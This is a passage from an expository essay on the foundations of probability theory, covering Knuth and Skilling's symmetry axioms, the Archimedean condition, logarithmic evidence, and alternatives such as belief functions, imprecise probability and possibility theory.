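If some regrading made the values add, the total for the four lower statements would be less than the total for the four higher ones. But both totals contain a, c and d twice and b and e once, so they are equal, and no such regrading exists. The mathematicians Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published an example of this kind in 1959. With enough extra copies of the sectors, one could join the four lower statements into one statement and the four higher ones into another, and the conflict would violate axiom 1. Extra copies serve the same purpose here as the density assumption in repairs of Cox's proof.

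Axiom 5 has a similar gap. It excludes Halpern's measure on twelve faces only if it also covers chains whose values never occur together among those faces.

In a discussion of the preprint, also titled *Foundations of Inference*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter found it suspicious that a paper about finitely many atoms later assumes arbitrarily many with exactly equal values. We might know enough about the atoms to give each a different value. The proof does require these copies, as the spinner example shows, although another reader replied that it only allows them. Knuth and Skilling deal only with finite sets, but their theorem does not hold for every finite set taken alone.

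### The missing axiom

The same commenter found a rule that satisfies axioms 1 and 2 for any number of copies and still isn't addition. Write [a] for the whole part of a number and {a} for the remainder, so that 2.5 has whole part 2 and remainder 0.5. The rule is

a ⊕ b = [a] + [b] + (2/π) arctan(tan(π{a}/2) + tan(π{b}/2)).

The rule adds whole parts in the ordinary way. To combine fractional parts, which lie between 0 and 1, it maps them onto the positive numbers with a scaled tangent, adds them, and maps the sum back below 1 with the inverse function. Two copies of 0.5 therefore combine to give about 0.705, three give 0.795, ten give 0.937 and a hundred give 0.994, and no number of copies reaches 1.

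Grouping does not affect the result, because it affects neither the whole parts nor the stretched remainders. Of two values, the one with the larger whole part is larger, and if the whole parts are equal, the one with the larger remainder is larger. Joining the same value to both changes neither comparison, so it preserves their order.

Suppose a regrading Θ turned this rule into addition. Two copies of 0.5 rank above one copy, so Θ(0.5) must be positive. The value of n copies would be n × Θ(0.5), which would have to stay below Θ(1) for every n. No real number is large enough to be Θ(1), so no such regrading exists.

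The rule violates the Archimedean condition, because combining any number of copies of 0.5 under it never gives more than 1. As with the coin that can land on its edge, every value is an ordinary real number, and the violation comes from how the values combine.

*Ordered groups and topology* (2015) presents Otto Hölder's 1901 theorem that every ordered group satisfying the Archimedean condition behaves like a set of real numbers under addition. A group is a system with an associative operation in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Commutativity again follows without being assumed, which is useful because, as *How robustly can you predict the future?* (2022) points out, one usually cannot know in advance that such a group is commutative. Knuth and Skilling prove a similar result without using inverses, because no statement undoes another when the two are joined by OR.

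Knuth and Skilling's published proof assumes the Archimedean condition, although their numbered axioms do not include it. In a paragraph on accuracy in Appendix A, they assume that the value of a new atom d is bounded below, since otherwise atoms of that type would "never have measurable effect", and bounded above, since otherwise a single one "always overwhelms everything else". Together these assumptions exclude the commenter's rule. Under that rule, no number of copies of 0.5 reaches 1, so 0.5 is too small to add to a scale made of copies of 1, and 1 is too large to add to a scale made of copies of 0.5. The proof in the preprint, which the commenter was criticising, has no such paragraph.

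### How much does the condition cost?

In this example, the Archimedean condition isn't needed if the number of atoms is fixed. If there are at most a hundred copies of 0.5, we can relabel 0.5 as 1 and the old value 1 as 101, and ordinary addition will keep everything in order. The commenter accepted that the rule can be regraded into addition when there are few atoms. The relabeling fails only when the number of copies is unlimited, but the proof uses unlimited copies to exclude cases like the spinner. Knuth and Skilling therefore need the Archimedean condition because they also assume that unlimited copies are available.

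Somebody might still reject the condition, because a coin's landing on its edge, or a dart's hitting one exact point, could seem less plausible than any ordinary long shot but more plausible than a contradiction. The calculus still works without the condition. In the commenter's rule, the whole parts and the stretched remainders each obey a sum rule, and Arnborg and Sjödin's extended probability keeps the usual arithmetic with infinitesimals included. But plausibility can no longer be represented by a single real number that adds. An infinitely small value affects a comparison only when the ordinary values are tied, so it would rarely change a practical conclusion.

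The assumption is therefore a minor problem for a working scientist and a bigger one for the claim that symmetry alone leads to probability. Knuth and Skilling want each axiom to be "compelling in that its denial would be intolerable", but a person could easily tolerate denying this one.

### New premises in 2018

Skilling and Knuth (2018), in *The symmetrical foundation of Measure, Probability and Quantum theories*, start from a different list, and order is no longer on it. They have in mind things like fruit in a shopping basket, and make four assumptions:

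1. **Closure.** Combining two separate objects gives another object.
2. **Commutativity.** The order of the objects does not matter.
3. **Associativity.** Grouping does not matter.
4. **Limitless.** One can always add another equivalent object, and A, 2A, 3A and so on are all different.

The fourth assumption makes the unlimited supply of atoms explicit. Skilling and Knuth mean that only resources and patience limit how many objects anyone can add, not that there are infinitely many objects. The assumption also excludes combining two values by taking the larger, since A combined with A would then be no different from A. It does not exclude the commenter's rule, because one, two and three copies of 0.5 all have different values under that rule.

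The conclusion is also weaker, because objects now correspond to lists of numbers, which add entry by entry. Two objects are commensurable if some number of copies of one is equivalent to some number of copies of the other. The list gets another entry whenever a new object is not commensurable with the earlier ones. In the commenter's rule, 0.5 and 1 are not commensurable, so they need two entries, one for the whole part and one for the stretched remainder. The 2018 theorem allows this case, which the 2012 proof had to exclude.

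Getting back to a single number requires all the objects to be commensurable, meaning that some whole number of copies of one equals some whole number of copies of any other. No positive quantity can then be infinitely small compared with another, so this requirement includes the Archimedean condition. Taken literally, it is stricter than that condition, because lengths of 1 and √2 are Archimedean but no whole number of one equals a whole number of the other. Skilling and Knuth treat commensurability as a practical judgement. They would usually count π and 3.14159265358979 as equivalent, for example, so that circumferences and diameters can share a scale.

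They also derive the product rule differently. If A consists of B and C, that remains true when A is part of something larger. From this they infer that the value of a part relative to a whole is proportional to the part's own value, so the values along a chain multiply. They therefore derive the associativity of chains instead of assuming it as an axiom. In their example, everything is made of equally weighted base states. B has two, C has four and the whole has nine, so A has six. A is then 6/9 of the whole and B is 2/6 of A, and multiplying these fractions gives B's share of the whole, 2/9.

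This argument assumes that if states are equally plausible on one supposition, they remain so on any other that allows them all. In Halpern's example with twelve faces, suppose face 10 consists of three base states and face 11 of two. Face 10 then has 3/5 of the pair's plausibility, and if the base states stay equally plausible, it must keep that share when face 12 is also possible. In Halpern's measure its share falls very slightly, so the assumption is needed to exclude the measure. It is a further assumption about degrees of plausibility, although it is obvious for the sectors of a pie chart, which Skilling and Knuth regard as equivalent to probabilities, because a sector's area does not depend on which other sectors one is considering.

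## What does the logarithm in Knuth's result say about repeated experiments?

In *Foundations of Inference*, Knuth and Skilling use the associativity theorem, which also gave them the sum rule, to derive a function Θ of probability whose values add along a chain of implications. Their product theorem, which they prove in an appendix, shows that Θ must be a logarithm.

The die shows where the theorem's equation comes from. Given that the roll is even, "two" and "four" each have probability 1/3, and "two or four" has 2/3. "Even" itself has probability 1/2. Widening the supposition from "even" to "a number from one to six" adds the same amount, Θ(1/2), to the Θ-value of all three statements. Afterwards the probabilities of "two" and "four" must still add up to that of "two or four". Let Ψ be the inverse of Θ, which turns Θ-values back into probabilities. Write ξ, η and ζ for the Θ-values of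 "two", "four" and "two or four" given "even", and τ for Θ(1/2). Then

Ψ(τ + ξ) + Ψ(τ + η) = Ψ(τ + ζ(ξ,η)),

where ζ depends on ξ and η but not on τ. According to the product theorem, if this holds for all real τ, ξ and η, and Ψ is positive, the only solution is

Ψ(x) = Ce^(Ax),

where A and C are constants. Its inverse is Θ(p) = (1/A) log(p/C). Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the number behind it, so the wider supposition halves all three probabilities, and 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. C can be 1, and A only sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats, and logarithms to base 2 give bits, with about 1.44 bits to the nat.

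Knuth and Skilling get the same equation when they combine statements from unrelated problems, so the logarithm is also the scale on which independent results add.

### Doubling and the golden ratio

The proof uses two special cases of the equation and then plays them against each other:

1. **Doubling.** If ξ = η, the two terms on the left are equal, so the right-hand side is twice either of them. Some fixed shift a therefore doubles Ψ from any starting point: Ψ(x + a) = 2Ψ(x). This leaves Ψ free to vary between one step and the next.
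2. **The golden ratio.** Now choose ξ and η so that ζ exceeds ξ by some amount b and exceeds η by 2b. Then Ψ(x) = Ψ(x − b) + Ψ(x − 2b), which is the rule for Fibonacci numbers. Its solutions combine a part that grows by the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, at each step of b with a part that shrinks by the same factor and alternates in sign.
3. **Boundedness.** Take m steps of b one way and n steps of a back, choosing m so that the end point always stays within 2b of the start. The steps of b multiply the growing part by 1.618^m, and the steps of a divide it by 2ⁿ. Unless these factors stay in balance, Ψ takes arbitrarily large values inside one short interval. Knuth and Skilling reject this as "unacceptable", so b/a must be log 1.618 / log 2, about 0.694. Ψ is then exponential at every point these steps can reach.
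4. **Filling in.** Because b/a is irrational, those points come arbitrarily close to every real number, and the exponential extends to all of them.

In the LessWrong thread *Foundations of Inference*, the commenter who found the missing Archimedean condition also thought this theorem in the draft needed a further requirement, perhaps that Ψ always increases. The theorem does need one if Ψ only has to be positive. Some functions f satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y without being constant multiples of x, and for a suitable choice of f, Ψ(x) = e^(f(x)) solves the equation. Such functions are unbounded on every interval, so the boundedness used in step 3 is an additional assumption.

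This assumption is harmless here because the associativity theorem supplies a Θ that preserves order. Ψ therefore increases, so between any two points it can't exceed its value at the upper one. Requiring the equation to hold for all real τ, ξ and η is more restrictive, because it again needs far more statements than a small problem contains.

### The probability of an exact record

Applying the product rule repeatedly gives the probability of a series of results as the product of each result's probability given the ones before it. The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum with one term for each result. If the trials are independent, earlier results make no difference, and each term depends only on the outcome of its own trial.

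Each toss of a fair coin adds log(1/2), or −0.693 nats, to the logarithm of the probability of a given sequence. The logarithm falls in proportion to the number of tosses n, so the probability falls exponentially, as 2⁻ⁿ. For 100 tosses, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Every exact record of 100 fair tosses has this probability, whether it is all heads or an irregular mixture. Such an improbable record is no reason by itself to doubt the coin, since some record had to occur. Less specific statements can be much more probable. "Sixty heads, in any order" covers about 1.4 × 10²⁸ records, so its probability is about 0.011.

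For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, each head contributes −0.511 nats and each tail −0.916, so the total depends on the number of heads. It falls by 0.673 nats per toss on average.

### Two coins

We learn from the probability of a record by comparing it under rival hypotheses. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of bias after the tosses are the prior odds times the ratio of the record's probability under bias to its probability under fairness. Each head therefore adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 nats to the log odds of bias, and each tail subtracts 0.223.

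| Record | Evidence for the 60% coin | Odds on the 60% coin | Probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 heads in 100 | 2.01 nats | 7.5 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 20.1 nats | about 560 million to 1 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ten times as many tosses, with the same proportion of heads, give ten times the evidence, which raises the odds to the tenth power. If the coin is the 60 per cent one, the expected evidence per toss is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201 nats. A different prior changes only the starting point. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin would start 6.9 nats behind and need about 340 tosses, on average, to reach even odds.

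The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* has a similar example with 72 heads in 100 tosses, comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Even if the fair coin was 100 times as probable beforehand, it is only 0.0056 times as probable as the biased coin after the tosses. The tosses favor the biased coin by 9.8 nats, which exceeds the fair coin's prior advantage of 4.6 nats.

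People were adding up evidence in this way before Cox's theorem. The mathematician Alan Turing did it in a Second World War paper on codebreaking, now available as Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*. His unit was the deciban, and ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. In his example, which uses statistics he admitted were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man in question died in bed, which adds 4.3 decibans for heart failure. His father died of it, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. Together with the prior, these give 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Good called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility", a narrower sense than the word usually has, and treated a gain in it as the amount of evidence.

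Turing could add logarithms because he already had a rule for multiplying probabilities, whereas Knuth and Skilling derive that rule from the logarithm.

### Information and divergence

Knuth and Skilling also use the logarithm to measure information. Learning that a possibility with probability q is true gives −log q of information, which they equate with surprise. Learning that a fair die shows an even number gives log 2, or 0.69 nats. Learning next that the number is a six gives log 3, or 1.10 nats. The total is log 6, or 1.79 nats, the same as learning "six" at once.

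News can also change the probabilities without settling the question. If they change from q₁, q₂, … to p₁, p₂, …, the information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

H(p|q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

Knuth and Skilling derive this formula by looking for a quantity to minimise when new constraints change the values of the atoms. The associativity theorem implies that the quantity is a sum with one term for each atom. They then take two unrelated problems, about card suits and musical keys, where they already know that the values must multiply. For the minimum to give these values, the derivative of each term has to turn a product into a sum, so it must be a logarithm plus a constant. Integrating it gives terms of the form m log m, and a suitable choice of constants makes the minimum zero when nothing changes. The argument assumes that such a quantity exists and that harder constraints always increase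 it.

In *Measuring Questions*, Knuth had earlier derived a related formula by treating a question as the set of statements that answer it. He asked how far one question answers another, and assumed that for the simplest questions this depends only on the probability of the corresponding statement. By a theorem of Aczél and colleagues, the measure can then be built only from Shannon's entropy and the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The second term drops out if very improbable answers must count for very little. Entropy is the average information gained by learning which atom is true. If the probabilities that Alice, the Knave or no one stole the tarts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, learning which is true gives 1.36 bits on average, compared with 1.58 if all three were equally probable.

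For the two coins, divergence is the average rate at which evidence builds up. When the 60 per cent coin is tossed repeatedly, an observer who knows which coin it is has an average surprise of 0.673 nats per toss, and one who thinks it is fair has 0.693. The difference is the divergence, 0.0201 nats. If the coin is fair and the observer thinks it is the 60 per cent coin, the divergence is 0.0204 nats. The two figures differ because divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and Knuth and Skilling stress that it is therefore not a distance. They apply it to a single change of probabilities, whereas the rate comes from adding up the logarithms toss by toss.

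### What convergence on the truth requires

The product theorem explains why log-probabilities add, but the sum is guaranteed to favour the right hypothesis only under several further conditions. *Foundations of Inference* contains no theorem that repeated experiments lead to the truth.

One is that the tosses are independent given each hypothesis. Suppose a clerk records each of 100 tosses ten times, so that 60 heads in 100 looks like 600 in 1,000. Anyone who adds the logarithms as if the entries were independent will give the fair coin a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.12. The tosses are not independent for someone who does not know which coin it is. With even priors, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.55 to 0.59 after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

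Convergence also relies on the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent results is very probably close to its expected value. The 0.0201 nats is only an average. With the 60 per cent coin, 100 tosses produce 55 heads or fewer about 18 per cent of the time, and the evidence then favours the fair coin. With 1,000 tosses, the chance that the evidence favours the fair coin is less than one in a thousand. The law of large numbers follows from the sum and product rules once the tosses are independent, so it needs no new axiom about plausibility. A stronger version, in which the average converges with probability 1 over an infinite series, also uses countable additivity, which Knuth and Skilling's finite system does not include.

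The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a convergence theorem of this kind. If a rival to the true hypothesis gives different probabilities for some possible observations, a long enough series of observations will very likely be far less probable under the rival than under the true hypothesis. The theorem uses no priors, but the conclusion that the true hypothesis ends up with a probability near 1 depends on them. If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, the logarithm of that prior is minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can offset it.

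The true hypothesis must also be among the candidates. Turing imagined three intercepted messages, each with VG as its 17th and 18th letters. He put the prior probability of a rule requiring this at about one in five million, and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 in favor of the rule. He called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities, a permanent rule or random letters. The rule might hold for only one day, for example, or VG might stand for a common pair such as TH.

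The probabilities can converge on one hypothesis even if every candidate is false. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) describes the case of finitely many hypotheses, all with positive priors, and independent observations from one fixed distribution. The probability of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth goes to 1, provided no other hypothesis ties with it. Suppose the coin lands heads 57 per cent of the time, and the only candidates are still 50 and 60 per cent. With 570 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 2,900 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent, which is wrong. More tosses would make the odds more extreme.

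### Observing a probability

In their 2018 paper, Skilling and Knuth "posit" repeated independent experiments to connect probabilities with measurements. In each experiment, an object either is or is not in some target state, and the probability can be observed as the long-term success ratio. To simplify the analysis, they let successes arrive at random moments with a fixed average rate, so the experimenter only has to count successes over time.

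Skilling and Knuth use this set-up to derive a rule of quantum theory, and the logarithm appears again. They represent each interaction between the object and a probe by a pair of numbers, which turns out to be a complex number with a size and an angle. When one step follows another, their angles add, and so do their values of log p and the logarithms of their sizes. They infer that log p is a linear function of the angle and the logarithm of the size, and argue that the angle must drop out, so p is some power of the size. Observed rates determine which power. Two independent sources that each supply one object per unit of time must together supply two on average, and this works only if p is the square of the size, which is the Born rule.

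The argument assumes the repeated experiments rather than deriving them from the symmetries. Even with them, the observed ratio only estimates the probability. In 1,000 tosses of the 60 per cent coin, the proportion of heads will be between 0.57 and 0.63 with probability about 0.95. That statement already uses the probability calculus that the experiment is meant to connect with observation.

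## Must a degree of belief be a single number?

Cox's theorem relies on two premises that critics often attack together. The first, the scalar assumption, is that every plausibility is a single real number, so any two plausibilities can be compared. The second is that the plausibilities of a compound statement's parts determine the plausibility of the whole, through the function S for "not A" and the function F for "A and B". One can reject either premise and keep the other. A system could give each statement one number but have no rule for calculating the number for "not A" from the number for A, or it could give each statement two numbers and still have exact rules for combining them.

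Halpern calls real-valued belief a strong assumption. Glenn Shafer, whose theory of belief functions does without this assumption, published comments on Van Horn's guide to Cox's theorem in 2004. Vukutu's *Limits of Bayesianism* (2011) reports that Shafer objected to the theorem's assumption that a real-valued function should represent belief.

### Two coins with the same probability

Suppose you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. Heads seems to have probability 1/2 for both coins, so the probability alone appears not to reflect how much more you know about the first.

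The usual reply is that the same data affect the probability of heads differently for the two coins. Let θ be the second coin's chance of landing heads, and suppose that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The probability of heads on the first toss is the average of θ, which is 1/2. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of θ², which is 1/3. By the product rule, the probability of a second head after a first is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. For the fair coin, that probability is still 1/2.

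| Tosses so far | Next toss heads, fair coin | Next toss heads, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 head in 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row the two coins again have the same probability of heads, but you now know much more about the second one. Another head would raise its probability only to 0.505, whereas the first head raised it to 2/3.

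Even before anyone tosses the coins, they also differ in the probability of two heads in a row, which is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the other. A single number for each statement can therefore represent the difference between the coins, although the number for "heads on the next toss" is the same for both.

### Does the uniform prior express ignorance?

The 2/3 comes from the uniform prior, and other priors that treat heads and tails alike give different answers. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, one head raises the probability of another to 1. If θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, one head raises the probability of another only to 0.52. Symmetry between heads and tails fixes the probability of heads on the first toss at 1/2, but it barely constrains the probability of a second head after the first.

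It is also unclear which quantity should have the uniform prior. In *Why Not Bayes*, the philosopher John Norton discusses a version of a puzzle by Richard von Mises. A goblet contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. If we give this ratio a uniform prior, the probability that there is more wine than water is 2/3. But the ratio of water to wine is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we give that ratio a uniform prior instead, the same probability is 1/3.

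Giving the logarithm of the ratio a uniform prior avoids this difficulty, because it treats wine and water alike, and makes the probability 1/2. Jaynes looked for priors in this way, by listing the changes to a problem that should make no difference to someone with the given information. Van Horn admires the method but grants that listing too few changes leaves several candidate priors and listing too many can leave none. He also cites Kass and Wasserman's review of the many methods for constructing such priors, and concedes that people do not agree on which to use.

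The uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads is a definite opinion about coins. It makes a chance below 0.1 as probable as one between 0.45 and 0.55, which hardly anyone would believe of a coin from their own pocket. So the reply about the two coins shows that single numbers can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but it relies on a prior that cannot be derived from ignorance alone.

### Belief and doubt

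Shafer set out the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) describes the theory's origins, which include Arthur Dempster's upper and lower probabilities.

A user of the theory distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities. The belief in a statement A, written Bel(A), is the total weight on sets in which every possibility makes A true. The doubt about A is Bel(not A). Belief and doubt need not add up to 1, because some weight may lie on sets that contain both possibilities that make A true and possibilities that make it false.

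For the fair coin, half the weight is on heads and half on tails, so belief and doubt are both 1/2. For the unknown coin, all the weight can go on the set "heads or tails", so belief and doubt are both 0.

Suppose somebody tosses the unknown coin out of sight and a witness reports heads. You think the witness is reliable with probability 0.8, and that an unreliable witness's report gives you no information. Then 0.8 of the weight moves to heads and 0.2 stays on "heads or tails". Belief in heads is 0.8, and doubt is still 0. To calculate the probability of heads, you would also need the probability of heads if the witness is unreliable. If that is 1/2, heads has probability 0.9.

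Dempster's rule combines independent evidence. If a second witness, reliable with probability 0.6, also reports heads, the probability that at least one of them is reliable is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, which becomes the belief in heads. If the second witness reports tails instead, they can't both be reliable. The rule discards that case, which had probability 0.48, and rescales the rest. Belief in heads is then 0.32/0.52 = 0.62 and belief in tails is 0.12/0.52 = 0.23, which leaves 0.15 uncommitted.

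The first witness's report increases the belief in heads without reducing the belief in tails, which was already 0. In a 1999 mailing list discussion, Van Horn argued that any evidence for A is evidence against "not A", since exactly one of them is true. He thought that increasing one belief without decreasing the other would mean admitting that both might be true. But the report does count against tails, because it reduces the weight that could still turn out to support tails from 1 to 0.2. In a reply to Philippe Smets, who used belief functions, Van Horn accepted that he and Smets were probably using "degree of belief" for different things.

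Norton also objects that the belief function for complete ignorance gives 0 both to contradictions and to every statement that might be false, so complete ignorance looks like complete disbelief. This is a problem only if we look at belief alone, because the doubt about a contradiction is 1 and the doubt about heads on the unknown coin is 0.

Shafer's own example is whether there is life around the star Sirius. If "life" and "no life" are equally probable, life has probability 1/2. If "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" are equally probable, life has probability 1/3. A belief function can give life a belief of 0 with either list of possibilities. Van Horn replies that the lists represent different information, because only the longer one includes the fact that life needs planets.

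That removes the inconsistency, but irrelevant detail can change equal probabilities too, as it did when "not red" was divided into "blue" and "green".

### Lower and upper probabilities

Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which Norton also discusses, uses two prices for de Finetti's promise to pay one unit of money if a statement is true. The lower probability of the statement is the highest price at which you would buy the promise, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it. For heads, both might be 0.5 on the fair coin, but they might be 0.3 and 0.7 on the unknown coin. At prices between 0.3 and 0.7, you would neither buy nor sell.

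Nobody can use these prices to guarantee you a loss. If you buy promises on both heads and tails at 0.3 each, you pay 0.6 and are sure to receive 1. If you sell both at 0.7, you receive 1.4 and pay out 1.

The interval can also stand for a set of probability distributions, one for each value of θ from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower probability of two heads in a row is then 0.09, and the upper probability is 0.49.

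Someone who uses intervals cannot compare every pair of statements. If their interval for heads on the unknown coin runs from 0.3 to 0.7, they rank it neither above nor below heads on the fair coin. Nor do they consider the two equally plausible, because then they would have to rank heads on the unknown coin below heads on a third coin that they know lands heads 51 per cent of the time, and the interval doesn't support that ranking. They can still rank "two tosses agree" at least as high as "two tosses differ" for the unknown coin, because the first is at least as probable for every value of θ.

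Walley represents complete ignorance by a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. For the unknown coin, this could mean allowing every possible prior for θ. Norton points out that new evidence leaves the set of all distributions unchanged, so a person who starts with it cannot learn. Under some of the priors, the coin is nearly certain to be one that almost always lands tails, and even after a hundred heads the probability of another head is close to 0.

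A smaller set of priors avoids this. Suppose each prior is equivalent to having already seen two tosses, with anything from zero to two heads. The interval for the next toss starts at 0 to 1, narrows to 1/3 to 1 after one head, and reaches 0.59 to 0.61 after 60 heads in 100. The uniform prior is the member of the set that adds one head and one tail, which is why it gave 2/3. But the choice of two imaginary tosses is arbitrary. With ten, the interval after one head would be 1/11 to 1. Imprecise probability therefore still requires choosing a set of priors in place of a single prior, although the width of the interval shows how much the answer depends on which prior in the set is used.

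### What can be said for one number?

Norton rejects Jaynes's claim that a robot would have to store plausibilities as real numbers, because robots can represent and compute with many kinds of magnitudes and structures. Jaynes also argued in an appendix that real numbers can represent plausibilities in a finite domain if any two can be compared and the comparisons are transitive. Norton accepts this but finds the arguments for comparability and transitivity weak. He adds that these two conditions do not guarantee real numbers in general, as shown by the coin whose chance of landing on its edge is infinitely small.

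In *Quantifying Rational Belief*, Caticha (2009) defends the scalar assumption in reply to Norton. He agrees that our relations to statements are too complex for one number, since we can also rank statements by how much we want them to be true, by their relevance, or by how many bits it takes to write them down. But he claims to measure only the intensity of rational belief, and he defines an intensity as something that can only be greater or smaller. He also makes transitivity part of the definition.

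Caticha calls this claim a tautology. If so, it can't show that intensity is all that matters about how evidence supports a statement. Someone can agree with Caticha about intensity and still use two numbers, one for how far the evidence favours heads and one for how much evidence there is.

In the 1999 discussion, Van Horn argued that if a probability represents your own state of knowledge, it is absurd to put bounds on it as if you were unsure what you knew. Kathryn Laskey answered, "Are you sure of your state of knowledge? I'm not." Van Horn then suggested speaking instead of a state of information, which one has to lay out before solving a problem. This makes the state definite, but it does not show that the state determines a single probability. For example, "this coin may have any bias" is definite information, but it does not state a probability of heads.

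Van Horn's practical argument is better. A single number is simplest and lets people choose whatever has the greatest expected value. Someone whose degree of belief in heads is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 can't use that rule to decide whether to buy a promise on heads at 0.5. This is a good reason to use single numbers when making decisions, but it isn't a reason to think that using two numbers is inconsistent.

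### Do the parts determine the whole?

Norton's objection to Cox's functions applies however many numbers represent each plausibility. He thinks that anyone not already committed to probability will find it arbitrary to assume that the plausibility of A determines that of "not A", or that (B|C) and (A|B and C) determine the plausibility of "A and B" given C. Cox and Jaynes justified the rule for AND by describing how one would establish B first and then A. Norton replies that patterns of deduction often fail for weaker support. For example, if C implies A and implies B, it implies both together, but C can strongly support each of them while refuting their conjunction.

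Cox's own rule allows for that example, because it uses the plausibility of A given B. But Norton also asks why any function should exist. The plausibility of the conjunction might depend on some further quantity, or there might be no definite relation.

Belief functions give a clear example. In the earlier example of the Queen of Hearts' tarts, either Alice or the Knave stole them, or no one did. With no evidence, all the weight is on the set of all three possibilities, so Bel(Alice), Bel(Knave) and Bel(Alice or Knave) are all 0. Then a witness you think is reliable with probability 0.8 reports that someone stole the tarts but can't say who. Bel(Alice or Knave) rises to 0.8, while Bel(Alice) and Bel(Knave) stay at 0. The doubts about each suspect, Bel(not Alice) and Bel(not Knave), are also 0 before and after the report. Since these four numbers don't change, no function of them could give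 both 0 and 0.8 for Bel(Alice or Knave).

This state of mind is consistent. The evidence concerns whether there was a thief, and a user of belief functions leaves the 0.8 undivided between the two suspects, whereas probability theory requires dividing it.

### Caticha's reply

Caticha tries to meet Norton's objection by changing the axioms. He drops the function for NOT and derives the rules from AND and OR:

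1. He assumes that the plausibility of "A or B", given C, is some function of four numbers: (A|C), (B|C), (A|B and C) and (B|A and C). He assumes the same for "A and B", with another function. Both functions are smooth, and each applies to every subject.
2. If A and B exclude each other, the last two numbers both stand for impossibility, so the function for OR depends only on (A|C) and (B|C). Grouping does not matter in OR, and this makes the function addition after a suitable regrading.
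3. For AND there are seven combinations of two or more of the four numbers, not counting those that differ only by exchanging A and B. Caticha excludes three of the four pairs with examples, much as Van Horn did. He then uses associativity to show that the functions of three or four numbers reduce to functions of two. Only Cox's pair survives.
4. "A and (B or D)" is the same statement as "(A and B) or (A and D)". If B and D exclude each other, the function G for AND must satisfy G(u, v + w) = G(u, v) + G(u, w), so G is proportional to its second number. Since "A and C" is as plausible as A when C is given, G must be multiplication, apart from a constant.

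For the fair die, let A be "greater than three", B "four" and D "six". Then u is 1/2, v and w are both 1/3, and the equation in step 4 becomes 1/3 = 1/6 + 1/6.

The third step excludes the larger functions for AND, which Van Horn could not rule out. Caticha answers Halpern's counterexample in much the same way as Van Horn.

Caticha still assumes that the parts determine the whole, but in a weaker form that does not require him to choose two of the four numbers in advance. The tarts example still violates this premise, because "Alice" and "the Knave" exclude each other and so the four numbers are the same before and after the witness speaks. Caticha calls the premise a preconceived notion, and he requires functions because his goal is a quantitative theory. Norton also considers the version with four numbers, and again asks why the plausibilities, even if they are related, should be related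 by a function.

A good reason to want functional rules is that they save work. Someone who uses probability for a die needs one number for each of the six faces and can calculate the rest from the rules. With belief functions, they may need a separate weight for each of the 63 non-empty sets of faces. But one can reason consistently without functional rules.

### Taking the smaller of two numbers

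Possibility theory has functions for AND and OR but not for NOT. It replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers, as *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) explains. Each basic alternative gets a possibility between 0 and 1, and with finitely many alternatives at least one must get 1. A statement that covers several alternatives is as possible as the most possible of them. The necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility of "not A".

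Suppose the possibilities are 1 for the Knave, 0.7 for no one and 0.2 for Alice. The Knave is innocent if Alice did it or no one did, so the possibility of his innocence is 0.7, the larger of the two values. The necessity of his guilt is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If one reads necessity and possibility as lower and upper bounds, the probability that he did it is between 0.3 and 1.

For AND, one can take the smaller of two numbers. If the Knave's innocence has possibility 0.7, and Alice's guilt still has possibility 0.2 when we suppose him innocent, then "the Knave is innocent and Alice did it" has possibility 0.2. This rule is associative, but Cox's theorem excludes it by requiring strict increase. When the possibility of the Knave's innocence rises to 0.9, the possibility of the conjunction stays at 0.2. Cox's assumption that the rule has second derivatives also excludes it, because its rate of change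 jumps where the two numbers are equal.

Norton's proposal for complete ignorance gives an example. He assigns 1 to certain statements, 0 to contradictions and one middle value to everything else. Suppose the middle value is 1/2 and the same assignment applies on every supposition. The value of "A and B" is then the smaller of the value of A and the value of B supposing A. On one roll of a die, for instance, "even", "six, supposing even" and "even and six" all have the value 1/2. The rule for NOT is 1 − x, as in probability. But no function gives the value of "A or B" from the values of A and B, because "one or two" has the value 1/2 and "even or odd" has the value 1, although all four parts have the value 1/2. Halpern describes a finite example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade that has the same rules for AND and NOT and also has no function for OR.

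| | AND | NOT | OR, if the statements exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
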